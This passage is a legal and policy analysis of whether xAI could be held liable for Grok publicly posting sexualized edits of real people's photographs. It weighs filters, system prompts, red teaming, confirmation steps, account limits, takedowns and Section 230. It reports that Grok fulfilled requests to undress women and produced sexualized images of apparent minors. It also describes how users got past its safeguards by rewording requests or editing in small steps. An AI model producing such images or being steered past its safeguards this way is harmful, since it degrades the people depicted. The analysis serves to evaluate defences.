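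The Tennessee case needs the first change, since Grok posted none of those pictures. That change could be sweeping, because the teenagers' lawyers allege that a model able to make sexualized images of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children. If they are right, a safer model could not make lawful sexualized images of adults either, and jurors would have to weigh that loss.

xAI can find support in New York for the view that a safer design has to do the same job. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2008), a woman with lung cancer argued that cigarette companies should have sold only cigarettes with less tar and nicotine. She lost because nobody had shown that smokers found those cigarettes as satisfying, and satisfying smokers was the product's only function. xAI could say the same of users who chose Grok because it was less restrained.

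The comparison is weak because Grok has other functions and the person who enjoys the picture is not the one it harms. xAI would also struggle to count users' enjoyment of pornographic images of real people as a benefit, since its own policy banned such images.

The judges in *Adamo* also drew on a case about a quick-drying lacquer sealer. A water-based version was less flammable but took hours longer to dry, so it was not a substitute. If xAI called instant publication the whole point of a Grok reply, it could argue that a confirmation step has the same flaw. But pressing a button takes seconds and doesn't change the picture.

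A ruling summarized by the New York Appellate Digest is more useful to xAI. The judges treated it as settled that a table saw is not defective for lacking a particular guard, because the guard makes some cuts impossible. A rule that Grok must never put a real person in swimwear would likewise prevent some legitimate edits, such as a swimmer's edit of her own picture, but a confirmation step would not make any edit impossible.

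### What the public replies are good for

The public replies have benefits. Fontana and colleagues summarize a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand of 1.6 million fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service. Most of the requests concerned politics, and the two services' answers agreed to a significant degree with each other and with Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write. Caramancion found fewer personal attacks after corrections that involved Grok than after corrections that people made themselves, but the link may not be causal, because the people who call on Grok may simply be politer.

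Almost none of the fact-checking benefits depend on images. In the Delft data, Grok generated an image in only about 2.5% of all conversations. xAI could have kept every written reply public and changed only how Grok delivered images, so those benefits hardly count in a case about images.

Posting images publicly has some value. When a user restores an old photograph or makes a joke, everyone in the conversation can see it and suggest improvements. Public posting also has a safety benefit, because readers who see the request above a picture are less likely to mistake it for a real photograph than if the requester had posted it from a personal account.

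A new posting step could make some cases worse, which is one reason judges weigh a design change's effects on safety as well as its costs. The *Barker* opinion gives the example of a car's fuel tank. Moving it might prevent one kind of explosion but make other, more common crashes more dangerous. xAI could reduce this problem by letting the requester approve the picture and then posting it from Grok's account with the request attached.

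### A worked example

A rough calculation from the Delft data can treat the images in the 1,526 confirmed conversations as harmful and those in the other 48,515 as harmless, although some of the others were probably harmful too.

Let a safeguard stop a share *s* of the bad images and wrongly block a share *f* of the good ones. Let *H* be the average harm of a bad image and *V* the average value of a good one. Ignoring the fixed cost of building it, the safeguard is worth having if:

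*s* × 1,526 × *H* > *f* × 48,515 × *V*

This is the Hand formula with the lost good images as the burden and the prevented harm as P times L. Dividing both sides gives:

*H* / *V* > 31.8 × *f* / *s*

The 31.8 is the number of good images for each bad one. A safeguard that stopped 80% of the bad images and wrongly blocked 5% of the good ones would be worth adding if a bad image did more than about twice as much harm as a good image did good.

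The 80% and 5% are assumptions, not measurements. Changing them moves the threshold a great deal:

| Bad images stopped (*s*) | Good images blocked (*f*) | *H* / *V* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.9 |
| 50% | 20% | 12.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 31.8 |

The last row describes removing public images altogether, with no replacement. Even that would be justified if the harm from one bad image were more than about 32 times the benefit of a good one.

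The share of bad images matters as much as the quality of the safeguard, and that share was probably higher in early January, before X's restrictions. The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's 4.4 million images were sexualized. If all of those were bad, the threshold for the 80% and 5% safeguard would fall from 2 to 0.09. If only a quarter of them were bad, because the rest showed invented or consenting people, the threshold would be about 0.5.

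Substitution, by contrast, would raise the threshold. If half of the requesters whom the safeguard stopped had the same picture made and published by other means, the safeguard would prevent 40% of the harm instead of 80%, and the threshold would double to about 4.

The formula needs a small adjustment for a posting step, because a confirmation button slightly inconveniences every user but doesn't block any images. If the extra press reduced the value of each good image by 1%, that would be equivalent to wrongly blocking 1% of them. A button that deterred only three in ten bad posts would then have a threshold of about 1. But *H* would also be smaller, since it would cover only the harm of publication and the requester would still have the picture.

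A safeguard could also target accounts. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4.2% of those who requested images. If xAI had cut off each user after their first case, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, assuming it noticed each first case and nobody opened a new account. If those users made good images at the average rate and lost all of them, *f* would be 4.2% and the threshold about 3. The true *f* could be lower, since they would lose only the images they requested after the cutoff, or higher if they were unusually active.

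*H* and *V* are harder to estimate. The woman in South Carolina says she missed five hours of work, which even at $10 an hour comes to $50, before counting any distress. With a threshold of 2, the safeguard would be worthwhile unless the average good image was worth more than $25. Few people seem to value the images that highly. Many requesters stopped when X limited the feature to subscribers, whose cheapest plan cost $8 a month and included other benefits, although the trend may have been fading anyway. The woman's losses may not be typical, since some people never find out that they were depicted.

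The fixed cost of a safeguard is unlikely to change the answer. If one had cost $1 million to build and had stopped 80% of the 1.8 million sexualized images, it would have cost about 70 cents per image stopped.

### Objections to the weighing

Some critics would reject the exercise because humiliation has no price. The example even allows many small pleasures to outweigh one person's degradation, which is an ugly way to reason about a fake nude.

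However, jurors already put dollar amounts on distress and reputation when they award damages. The formula also requires only a ratio, which is easier to judge than a price. Lawmakers have set figures too, such as $750 in California's publicity statute and $150,000 in Masha's Law. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would allow between $150,000 and $250,000 for nonconsensual sexually explicit fakes, according to Baldocchi. If a bad image did $150,000 of harm, even removing every public image would be worthwhile unless the average good image was worth more than about $4,700.

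Those sums are a poor measure of the average loss because they partly serve to punish and deter, and a bikini edit may not qualify for them. Still, refusing to put a dollar value on the harm helps the people depicted only if jurors don't then treat it as zero. The example also gives no weight to the enjoyment of those who requested the bad images, and a court would almost certainly do the same. People who think consent should never be traded against convenience have better claims under privacy law, which protects a person's likeness regardless of how much others enjoyed using it.

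A more practical worry is that jurors may judge the design in hindsight. The danger looks obvious after millions of images, and they may blame xAI for failing to predict a craze. South Carolina law limits this risk by excluding most facts that came to light after distribution. If xAI distributed the product on December 24, when it opened editing to everyone, the January counts and the Delft study came too late to prove a defect.

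Maiberg's report from the previous May came early enough to suggest that xAI could have foreseen the risk. So did a July 2025 remark by a senior xAI employee, quoted by Berger Montague's lawyers, that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. At most, xAI could say that it did not foresee the scale of the harm.

Grok also differs from a truck, which leaves the factory once, because xAI ran the service every day. By January 3, when Grok altered the South Carolina woman's photograph, anyone on X could see the trend. A court could treat each day as a new distribution and so admit much more evidence. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.*, a judge who dissented in part would have admitted much of the later evidence anyway to show that the risk was foreseeable.

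xAI's changes in January raise a similar issue. Federal rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove that a product was defective, but allow it as evidence that the fix was feasible if the company denies that. Plaintiffs may not need it. By May 2025 Grok was already delivering some edited pictures through a link to a separate chat, so xAI could hardly deny that private delivery was possible.

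The last objection is that juries should not redesign software, because they can't test how a filter will handle requests nobody has made yet, and juries in different states could reach opposite conclusions about the same feature. The judges in *Adamo* had a related concern. They thought making every sale of regular cigarettes a ground for liability would amount to banning a lawful product, a decision they left to legislatures.

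Jurors in these cases, though, only decide whether one proposed change was worth making, after hearing experts from both sides, as they did with the Bronco's suspension. They don't design the product themselves. The Supreme Court of South Carolina also gave companies some protection by holding that a product is not defective merely because someone could make it safer. For instance, a bicycle without lights is not defective just because lights would make it safer.

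The objection is stronger against filters, which can fail in ways experts struggle to predict, than against a confirmation button, which any juror can understand. A verdict against xAI would also leave Grok on the market, since the company could change how it delivers images or keep the design and pay the people it harmed.

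## Could the model have refused the requests?

Most of the safer designs that plaintiffs propose would have Grok refuse to sexualize real people. xAI had some success with this in 2025. Grok began refusing requests to undress women after Maiberg's report in May, but by late December it was fulfilling them in very large numbers. No public account explains what changed.

Berger Montague's lawyers allege that xAI fell short on all five safeguards they list, from filtering the training data to testing before release. They add, for every safeguard except the model's instructions, that "the deepfakes would never have been created" if xAI had done the work properly.

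Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. A filter blocks only what its developer has decided to block. This weakens the argument that xAI ignored an industry standard, since the lawyers cite Google and OpenAI as companies that use these safeguards. However, a design can be defective even if competitors share it.

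### Training data

An image model learns from a collection of pictures. If the developer removes the sexual ones before training, the model becomes worse at drawing naked bodies, whatever the user types. Berger Montague's lawyers allege that xAI did not filter its data to the industry's standard. As evidence that its rivals did, they cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o and Google's model card for Imagen 4, public documents that describe each model and its safety measures.

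Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis, though, and a model can learn what a bikini looks like from beach photographs and clothing catalogs. Removing those images from the training data as well would make the model worse at ordinary uses. Filtering mistakes are also slow to correct, because the developer has to retrain the model.

Filtering the training data matters most for models that anyone can download, like Stability AI's. Users can remove other restrictions fairly easily, and the developer usually can't see what they request. In 2022 Stability AI said it had filtered sexual material from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, and one user called the decision "censorship". Researchers later found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it.

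Annika Martin, a lawyer for the Tennessee plaintiffs, told NPR that Stability AI removed its guardrails because nobody wanted to use the model with them. Stability AI called any suggestion that safety was not a top priority "categorically wrong". The popularity figures fit Martin's account, but users may have disliked version 2 for other reasons. If she is right, the company had a workable filter and gave it up, but it could cite the loss of users as evidence that the filter made the model less useful.

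### Instructions to the model

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a model receives with every request, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts, including one that placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless Grok was told otherwise. Another instruction barred Grok from creating or distributing child sexual abuse material, even fictional. Berger Montague's lawyers allege that Grok had no instruction to avoid deepfakes of women.

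The lawyers compare the actual text of xAI's system prompt with secondhand reports that OpenAI's and Google's prompts, which are private, forbid such images.

The lawyers conclude that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content a user requested. The quoted text supports a narrower claim, because it leaves room for other instructions to impose limits. The file names also refer to Grok 4 and a "thinking" version of Grok 4.1, which suggests that xAI wrote the instructions for the chatbot. If the chatbot passes picture requests to a separate image model, that model may follow other rules. xAI's records would show which instructions governed the public replies. If none of them mentioned real people, that would be a serious omission, since adding a sentence would take almost no effort.

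But models don't always follow their instructions. If the rule about children applied to the public replies in January, it did not prevent the sexualized images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found, although some of those images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

### Screening requests and finished pictures

A request screen is separate software that reads a user's request and can block it before the model generates an image. It stops blunt requests with little computation, but users can get around it by rewording them. Fontana and colleagues summarize Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents in which users got Grok to sexualize someone. Lefkowitz identified substitute terms that users chose to evade Grok's safeguards, which implies that Grok had safeguards.

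An image classifier checks the finished picture before anyone sees it, so rewording the request doesn't help the user much. Its weakness is that a picture of a woman in a swimsuit can look the same whether or not she posed for it.

Using both screens helps less than one might expect, because a request mild enough to pass the first will often produce a picture mild enough to pass the second. If each screen missed 20% of abusive requests and their misses were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. With overlapping misses, the share could be much closer to 20%.

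Berger Montague's lawyers allege that xAI did not "properly implement" request screening on X, and that it either had no image classifier or did not use one effectively. The wording suggests they don't know which is true.

In November the company said that it screens every request and checks every finished picture, according to Silverman. The statement gives no start date, so it doesn't establish which checks were running in January. The company also said that the protections are designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people", which may not cover a bikini edit. Still, since the company says it now screens everything, it will struggle to argue that screening was impractical less than a year earlier.

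### Testing before release

In red teaming, a developer hires outside experts to try to get past a model's safeguards. The tests show the developer which safeguards need work, but they don't block any requests. Berger Montague's lawyers allege that xAI did no "appropriate" red teaming. Oregon's lawyers make a similar allegation and add that Grok lacked independent evaluations and effective monitoring of the ways users found to get around its restrictions.

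Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try, but Maiberg had already described this misuse. Before opening image editing to everyone in December, xAI could have retested the requests that Grok had started refusing in the spring. If it did, its records would include the results. If it didn't, this is probably the plaintiffs' best example of an easy precaution that xAI skipped.

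### The January restriction and later tests

On January 14, X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The announcement did not cover the standalone Grok app. The same day, Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". He added that the rule would vary with local law (post reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Both rules depend on Grok being able to tell real people from invented ones.

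In a letter to xAI, 35 state attorneys general wrote that the company's new measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images, and asked for assurance that the measures were effective and durable (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). They recognized similar problems on other AI platforms but thought Grok "merits special attention" (Kelley Drye, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*).

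Later evidence about refusals is thin.

| When (2026) | Who looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| After the January restriction | Conger and colleagues | Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| February 19 to March 27 | Fontana and colleagues | About 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image were abusive |
| July | NPR, in Michigan Public | Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused to put a woman in a bikini; free Grok showed an image-loading error |
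| Shortly before November 23 | Virginia's investigators, in Popular AI | Inconsistent results |

NPR's test is the best public evidence that a mainstream chatbot can refuse this request. But NPR used a single prompt, seven months after the December rollout, and did not report when the two companies began refusing. Later evidence carries little weight in South Carolina, so a plaintiff there would want to know what rivals did in December 2025. Grok's error could have been a refusal, a fault or a limit on free accounts.

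The Delft figure doesn't show how often Grok refused. Oregon's lawyers also cite later tests in which Grok still produced sexualized images in some circumstances. A better test would send the same photographs and requests to several chatbots many times, and include harmless requests to count how often each chatbot wrongly refuses. No such comparison covering Grok before and after the restriction is known to be public.

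Virginia's inconsistent results matter because a requester can try again. If Grok refused a request nine times in ten and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting the picture (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). If it refused 99 times in 100, the chance would fall to about 10%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that blocks certain words will block them every time, but users can reword their requests.

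### Why screening one request at a time is weak

Some users sexualize a photograph through changes that each look harmless. Fontana and colleagues sorted the 1,526 confirmed conversations into eleven overlapping kinds of edit, such as changes to clothing, pose, body shape and background. About 42% involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, and only 5% involved swimwear, the change that NPR tested. Grok granted these requests after the restriction, so swimwear may be rare because xAI had started to block it.

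Fontana and colleagues write that 21% of the conversations consisted of only one request, 75% involved two or more kinds of edit, and 4% fitted none of the eleven kinds. Since these figures add up to 100%, the 21% probably counts conversations with one kind of edit, not one message. A single message can ask for several kinds of edit, and one change can count as more than one kind, so the study doesn't show how many users worked step by step over several messages. Some did, including one who disliked Grok's first picture and asked it to change the person's pose.

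A screen can catch this only if it covers the whole exchange. If a user makes five small changes in a row, each picture differs only slightly from the one before, and the total change shows only in comparison with the original photograph. Users may also attach a second picture, such as one of a costume, in which case the text of the request alone reveals little. Fontana and colleagues recommend a check before publication that considers the earlier posts, the request, any attached pictures and the result together.

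Even that may not be enough, because some abuse is clear only from an account's history. In the Tennessee case, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the stepfather made roughly 7,000 images from a single childhood photograph. They say xAI sent only one report about the girl to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, after he requested an especially violent picture. If that is right, a simple check for repeated sexual requests about the same photograph could have caught him much sooner. In the Delft data, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

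### What refusals cost

Any screen strict enough to catch mild abuse will also block some lawful pictures. The Delft study allows a rough estimate of how many. If xAI had used the researchers' AI model to block pictures before posting, it would have stopped the 1,526 confirmed cases. It would also have stopped 1,117 others that the model flagged by mistake, about 2.3% of the remaining conversations. The screen would be worthwhile if a bad picture did more than about three-quarters as much harm as a good one did good.

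The estimate probably overstates how well the screen would work. Nobody in the Delft data was trying to fool the researchers' model, and users would adapt once a screen began blocking them. xAI would also have to run a large model on every picture, which takes time and computing power. But xAI has information the researchers lacked, including each user's past requests.

Deciding what to block is harder. Even the Delft researchers, working from the same instructions, sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. A filter that blocks all edits into swimwear would also stop a clothing company from putting its swimsuit on a model it has hired.

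Satire is also difficult. Donald Trump was a target in 20 of the confirmed conversations, and in one a user asked for a picture of him in a sexualized costume. Such a picture may be degrading, political or both, and a court would be wary of requiring xAI to refuse it.

Telling whether a person is real is easier for edits than for new pictures. xAI could treat everyone in an uploaded photograph as real, though Grok would then refuse some edits of invented people. When a user asks for a new picture in words alone, Grok has to recognize the person from a name or a description, and it may not recognize a private person's name.

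A filter cannot detect whether the person depicted has consented. Berger Montague's lawyers say Grok should have ensured that people appeared in sexualized images only with their consent, which would mean checking the identity of both the requester and the person depicted. A simpler rule would be to refuse to sexualize any real person, even at their own request. The requester claimed to be the person in the picture in fewer than 4% of the confirmed Delft conversations, and those requesters could have used a different tool.

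## Could friction, delay or a separate posting step have reduced the harm?

Plaintiffs could argue that xAI should have changed how its pictures reached the public, even if the model stayed the same. Most such changes don't need software that can tell whether a picture is sexual or shows a real person. The table shows what each change would do when someone replies to a stranger's photograph on X and asks Grok to alter it.

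| Design | What would happen | Closest real example |
|---|---|---|
| **Private output** | Only the requester gets the picture, and can post it from their own account | The standalone Grok app |
| **Confirmation prompt** | Grok shows the requester the picture and posts it if they press a button | Twitter's 2021 prompt before offensive replies |
| **Waiting period** | Grok holds the picture while software or a person checks it | None known on X |
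| **Permission or opt-out** | Grok checks whether the person who posted the photograph allows edits | X's switch for new uploads |
| **Account limit** | Grok stops after a set number of pictures, or after an abusive request | X's early daily limits |
| **Payment or identity check** | Grok makes pictures only for people the company can trace | The paid limit of January 8, 2026 |
| **Fast removal** | Grok posts the picture, and X deletes it after a complaint | X's reporting forms |

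### Asking people to think again

In early 2021, before Musk bought the company, Twitter tested a prompt in a six-week randomized trial with 219,052 users (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*). When users pressed "Reply" on a message that Twitter's software rated as offensive, Twitter showed it to them again before posting it, and they could send, edit or delete it.

People sent 69% of the prompted messages as written, edited 22% and canceled 9%. Many edits changed little, for example by adding asterisks to a swear word. In a sample of 100 edited messages, 37 became less offensive, so the prompt stopped or made less offensive about 17% of the messages it interrupted. Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and about as many replies overall. The total effect was small partly because nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

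The prompt also became less effective with repetition, as users were more likely to send the message unchanged each time they saw it again. A confirmation step on every Grok picture would probably have the same problem, since regular users would soon press the button without thinking.

Image requesters might respond to a prompt less than Twitter's users did. The Twitter trial was aimed at people typing in anger, who might regret it a minute later, whereas someone who asks for a picture of a stranger in a bikini usually wants it. But many requesters in January were joining a trend, and casual participants may give up at a small obstacle. The prompt would also show requesters the finished picture for the first time.

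Newer experiments also found effects. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), between 66% and 78% of participants who had chosen to share disinformation still chose to share it after a prompt, depending on the type of prompt. The study compared people's intentions before and after the prompt, so some may have changed their minds because they were asked twice. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) reports a randomized trial on a research platform that included AI bots. Light prompts made users' posts less toxic, although few were toxic to begin with. None of these experiments tested sexualized images.

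If the results carry over, a confirmation button would stop between a tenth and a third of abusive posts. If it stopped only a tenth, the button would be justified, by the earlier calculation from the Delft data, only if publishing a bad image did about three times as much harm as publishing a good image did good, which jurors could easily find.

An individual plaintiff has a harder case to make, because she normally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented her own injury. Even in California, she has to prove that the design caused it. If nine in ten posts would have gone out despite a confirmation button, the one that harmed her probably would have too. The argument that the product should have had a button is therefore stronger for a regulator, which can count the total harm, than for a plaintiff suing over a single picture.

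The trial is more useful as evidence that adding friction was feasible. More than four years before the surge, the same platform had built a screen that paused a reply before publication. Katsaros and colleagues list Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest among the services that had adopted similar prompts, so xAI would struggle to argue that the idea was experimental.

### Showing the picture only to the requester

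Returning images privately adds a pause and means that requesters who want to share them must post from their own accounts. X's policy calls for permanently suspending the account that originally posts nonconsensual intimate images. That account was Grok's when it posted the images itself, whereas requesters who posted them by hand would risk their own. Embarrassment might not deter many people, since requesters on X were already making their requests publicly under their own account names.

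Most chatbots already separate generating an image from posting it. Fontana and colleagues contrast Grok with ChatGPT, which people typically use in a private conversation. An image made in ChatGPT reaches a social platform only if the user posts it there. OpenAI's Sora video app came closer to combining the two steps when it launched in September 2025, because it had a public feed of generated videos. But users chose whether to post each video, and people who had added their own likeness to the app could control who used that likeness.

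No known public study systematically compares how services link image generation to a public feed in late 2026. If Grok was the only major chatbot that published strangers' edited photographs automatically, plaintiffs could argue that xAI ignored the obvious option of separating generation from posting. xAI could reply that nobody else offered a public chatbot of this kind, so there was no industry practice to follow.

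Private output would not help people, such as the Tennessee teenagers, whose pictures could do damage without a public feed. It could also make the pictures worse if the company applied looser rules out of public view. Grok's app was already less strict than its account on X. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, on January 19 the group was still finding Grok Imagine material showing people it suspected were minors, and it alerted French regulators.

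For a separate posting step to help, the output would also have to be private. If a picture has a web address anyone can open, the requester can publish it by pasting the link. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

### Holding pictures for review

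A waiting period gives someone time to check a picture before the public sees it. Software could do the first check and pass doubtful pictures to a person.

Human review of every picture would have been expensive but possible. The Times's count works out to about 20,000 images an hour over the nine peak days. Assuming ten seconds per image, 57 reviewers would have to be working at any moment, which means a full-time staff of roughly 240. In the nine days before the surge, four reviewers at a time would have been enough. The job would also be unpleasant. Fontana and colleagues had only one person review their 2,643 flagged conversations, to limit how many people saw disturbing pictures.

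Reviewers, like a filter, can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. The delay would also spoil many harmless uses, since a joke in a fast conversation is worth little an hour later. X could spare some of those uses by delaying only edits of photographs that someone else had posted. A delay might have slowed the trend, because people reading a thread would have seen the request without its result, but nobody has tested that.

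Even if a review didn't change how requesters behave, it could still protect the people depicted, because a woman whose picture Grok has altered mainly needs other people not to see it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. Filtering offensive posts and comments changed what people saw without changing how they behaved.

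### Asking the person who posted the photograph

X knows which account posted each photograph, so it could ask the account holder for permission before Grok alters the photograph for anyone else. This step would require no judgment about the picture. It would also remove much of the difficulty of proving causation, because the woman in South Carolina posted the photograph herself and would surely have refused.

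People could get around the rule by saving the photograph and attaching it to their own request. The person who posted a picture is also not always the person in it, as with a group photograph or one posted by a former partner. The rule would still have stopped the simplest kind of abuse, a one-line reply beneath a woman's own post.

X later added a weaker measure, a switch in the upload menu that lets users stop Grok from making new versions of the picture or video they are posting, according to Social Media Today. Neither X nor xAI announced the switch, and users discovered it in the iPhone app, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*.

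Whether editing is opt-in or opt-out matters because an opt-out leaves a photograph open to editing unless its owner knows about the risk and finds the switch. The switch appears during upload, so it may not protect photographs already on X. In December, before the switch existed, PetaPixel found users suggesting that people upload pictures as GIFs, which removed the edit button but lowered the quality.

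### What the paid limit did

The paid limit of January 8 was the closest thing to a field test of these designs, though a messy one. Geo News (2026) attributes the estimate of about 1,500 sexualized images per hour after the limit began to Genevieve Oh, so it can be compared with her earlier count of about 6,700.

Oh also estimated that 85% of Grok's output was sexualized before the limit and about 60% afterward, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Those shares allow a rough estimate of how many images were not sexualized.

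| Images an hour, from Oh's estimates | January 5–6 | After the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized | 6,700 | 1,500 | −78% |
| Other | 1,200 | 1,000 | −15% |
| All | 7,900 | 2,500 | −68% |

A fall of 78% is large, but 1,500 an hour is still 36,000 a day, and the limit may not have caused the whole drop.

AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images in its sample before the limit and virtually all of them afterward. If the other users had stopped and verified users had carried on as before, the sexualized images would have fallen to about 1,470 an hour, which is close to Oh's count. But the non-sexualized images should then have fallen to about 260 an hour, and they hardly fell. The trend may also have been fading, or xAI may have begun to block more requests.

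Oh's counts also seem incomplete, since 7,900 an hour is well below the average of 20,000 in the Times's data. Her two sets of images are comparable only if she collected them in the same way.

Some requests probably moved elsewhere. The limit applied to replies from Grok's account, but Gold reported in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that everyone could still use the "edit image" button. Belanger (2026) reported the same in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* on the day the news broke. The standalone app was also free.

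Later figures are weaker evidence about the effect of requiring payment. By January 13 and 14, the share of images in AI Forensics' sample that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to under 10%. Charging for a tool doesn't change what subscribers can ask it to make, so the group inferred that X had added other safeguards.

### Does knowing who the requesters are help?

A payment check could deter people because the company can trace them. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* argues that subscribers are easier to hold accountable and that a banned user would find it much harder to open new accounts. But Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that tracing offenders helps only after the picture exists. Ashley St. Clair said many of the accounts that targeted her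 were already verified.

The later evidence mostly supports Ajder. Knowing who users are does little unless the platform acts on that information. All the abuse the Delft team found dates from a period when only subscribers could ask Grok's account for pictures. Nextdoor members join with their real names and home addresses, and the company still had enough offensive content to run trials of filters.

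X had good reason to act against people who made repeated requests. In the Delft data, 170 repeat requesters (20.3% of the abusive users) accounted for 857 of the 1,526 cases (56.2%). The nine most active were behind 309 cases, about 34 each in five weeks, counting only the conversations the researchers captured. X may have suspended some of these accounts without the researchers knowing, but repeat requesters made up a substantial share of the cases throughout the period.

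A cap on the number of pictures would be a poor way to stop such users. Thirty-four pictures in five weeks is less than one a day, although the true number was probably higher. Bloomberg reported that X had daily limits when it first offered the image tools for free, and the surge happened anyway. Over eight days in late December, 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images that AI Forensics collected, an average of between two and three each. A cap low enough to prevent much abuse would therefore have blocked a lot of ordinary use too.

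Suspending users after a confirmed case would target the abuse better. By the earlier calculation, it could have prevented at most 45% of the Delft cases, because it can't stop a user's first case. It would probably have prevented a smaller share in January, when many people were trying the trend for the first time.

Whether such a rule would help an individual plaintiff depends on who altered her photograph. If that user had altered other women's photographs the week before, she could argue that suspending him would have prevented her injury. xAI's records would show whether he had.

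### Removing pictures afterward

Fast removal starts only after the picture is public, and X has a bad record of responding to complaints about nudity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this by posting 50 AI-generated nude pictures of five invented women from ten new accounts, then reporting them while posing as the women. They reported half under X's policy on nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright infringement.

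In one test, X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the 25 reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and took no visible action against the five in the nudity group. If the generator delivered images privately, the threat of suspension would have to deter users from posting them, but X did not visibly act on that threat for nonconsensual nudity.

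The two groups probably fared differently because federal copyright law required X to act, while nothing outside the company enforced its nudity policy. X may have treated the pictures as unimportant because they averaged only about eight views each, but that can't explain the difference, since both groups had few views. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead author, Qiwei Li: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn’t." Since May 2026, a federal statute has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report.

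Copyright doesn't work well for most people shown in these pictures, because the photographer usually owns it. It helps mainly with selfies, and X gives the complainant's name and address to whoever posted the picture. The researchers' complaints to X were about exact copies of the originals, so the audit doesn't show how X would treat a complaint about a Grok edit of someone's selfie.

Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so a picture that X deletes after 25 hours may already have reached much of its audience. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) reports a similar problem with illegal content. In tests before the main audit, removing one copy of a picture left identical copies online, even on the same account, so people have to keep searching for pictures of themselves and report each one.

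Removal could work better when the image generator posts directly to the platform, because the companies have a record of every picture Grok posted and the request behind it. They could search that record without waiting for complaints and delete the pictures from Grok's own account. They evidently didn't do this thoroughly in January. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawsuit cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that some of the pictures were still public a week later.

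## How do courts separate product claims from immunity for users' posts?

A plaintiff who proves that Grok's design was defective could still lose under Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for other people's posts. The outcome depends partly on whether a picture Grok makes counts as someone else's content. It also depends on when someone can sue a platform over its design if another user's post contributed to the harm, an older question that courts haven't settled.

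### The statute and the *Barnes* test

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for an anonymous libel on its message boards, partly because it moderated them. The ruling gave companies an incentive not to moderate, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year to remove that incentive. The law's key sentence, section 230(c)(1), bars courts from treating the provider of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Denies Section 230 Defense in Products Liability Case* (2021).

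An interactive computer service is roughly anything that lets many people reach a server, including websites and apps. An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A platform that helps create a post can therefore lose its protection for that post. Courts usually ask whether the platform materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this test to a roommate-matching website. The site required users to answer questions about their sex and whether children would live with them, which allegedly violated housing law. It lost protection for those questions but kept it for what users wrote in an open comment box.

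The statute doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and since 2018 it has also had an exception for some sex-trafficking claims. Appeals courts disagree about whether a state's right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in 2021 that it does, in a suit by a newscaster whose photograph had appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit counts only federal intellectual property, so the San José plaintiffs probably can't use the intellectual property exception for their publicity claims.

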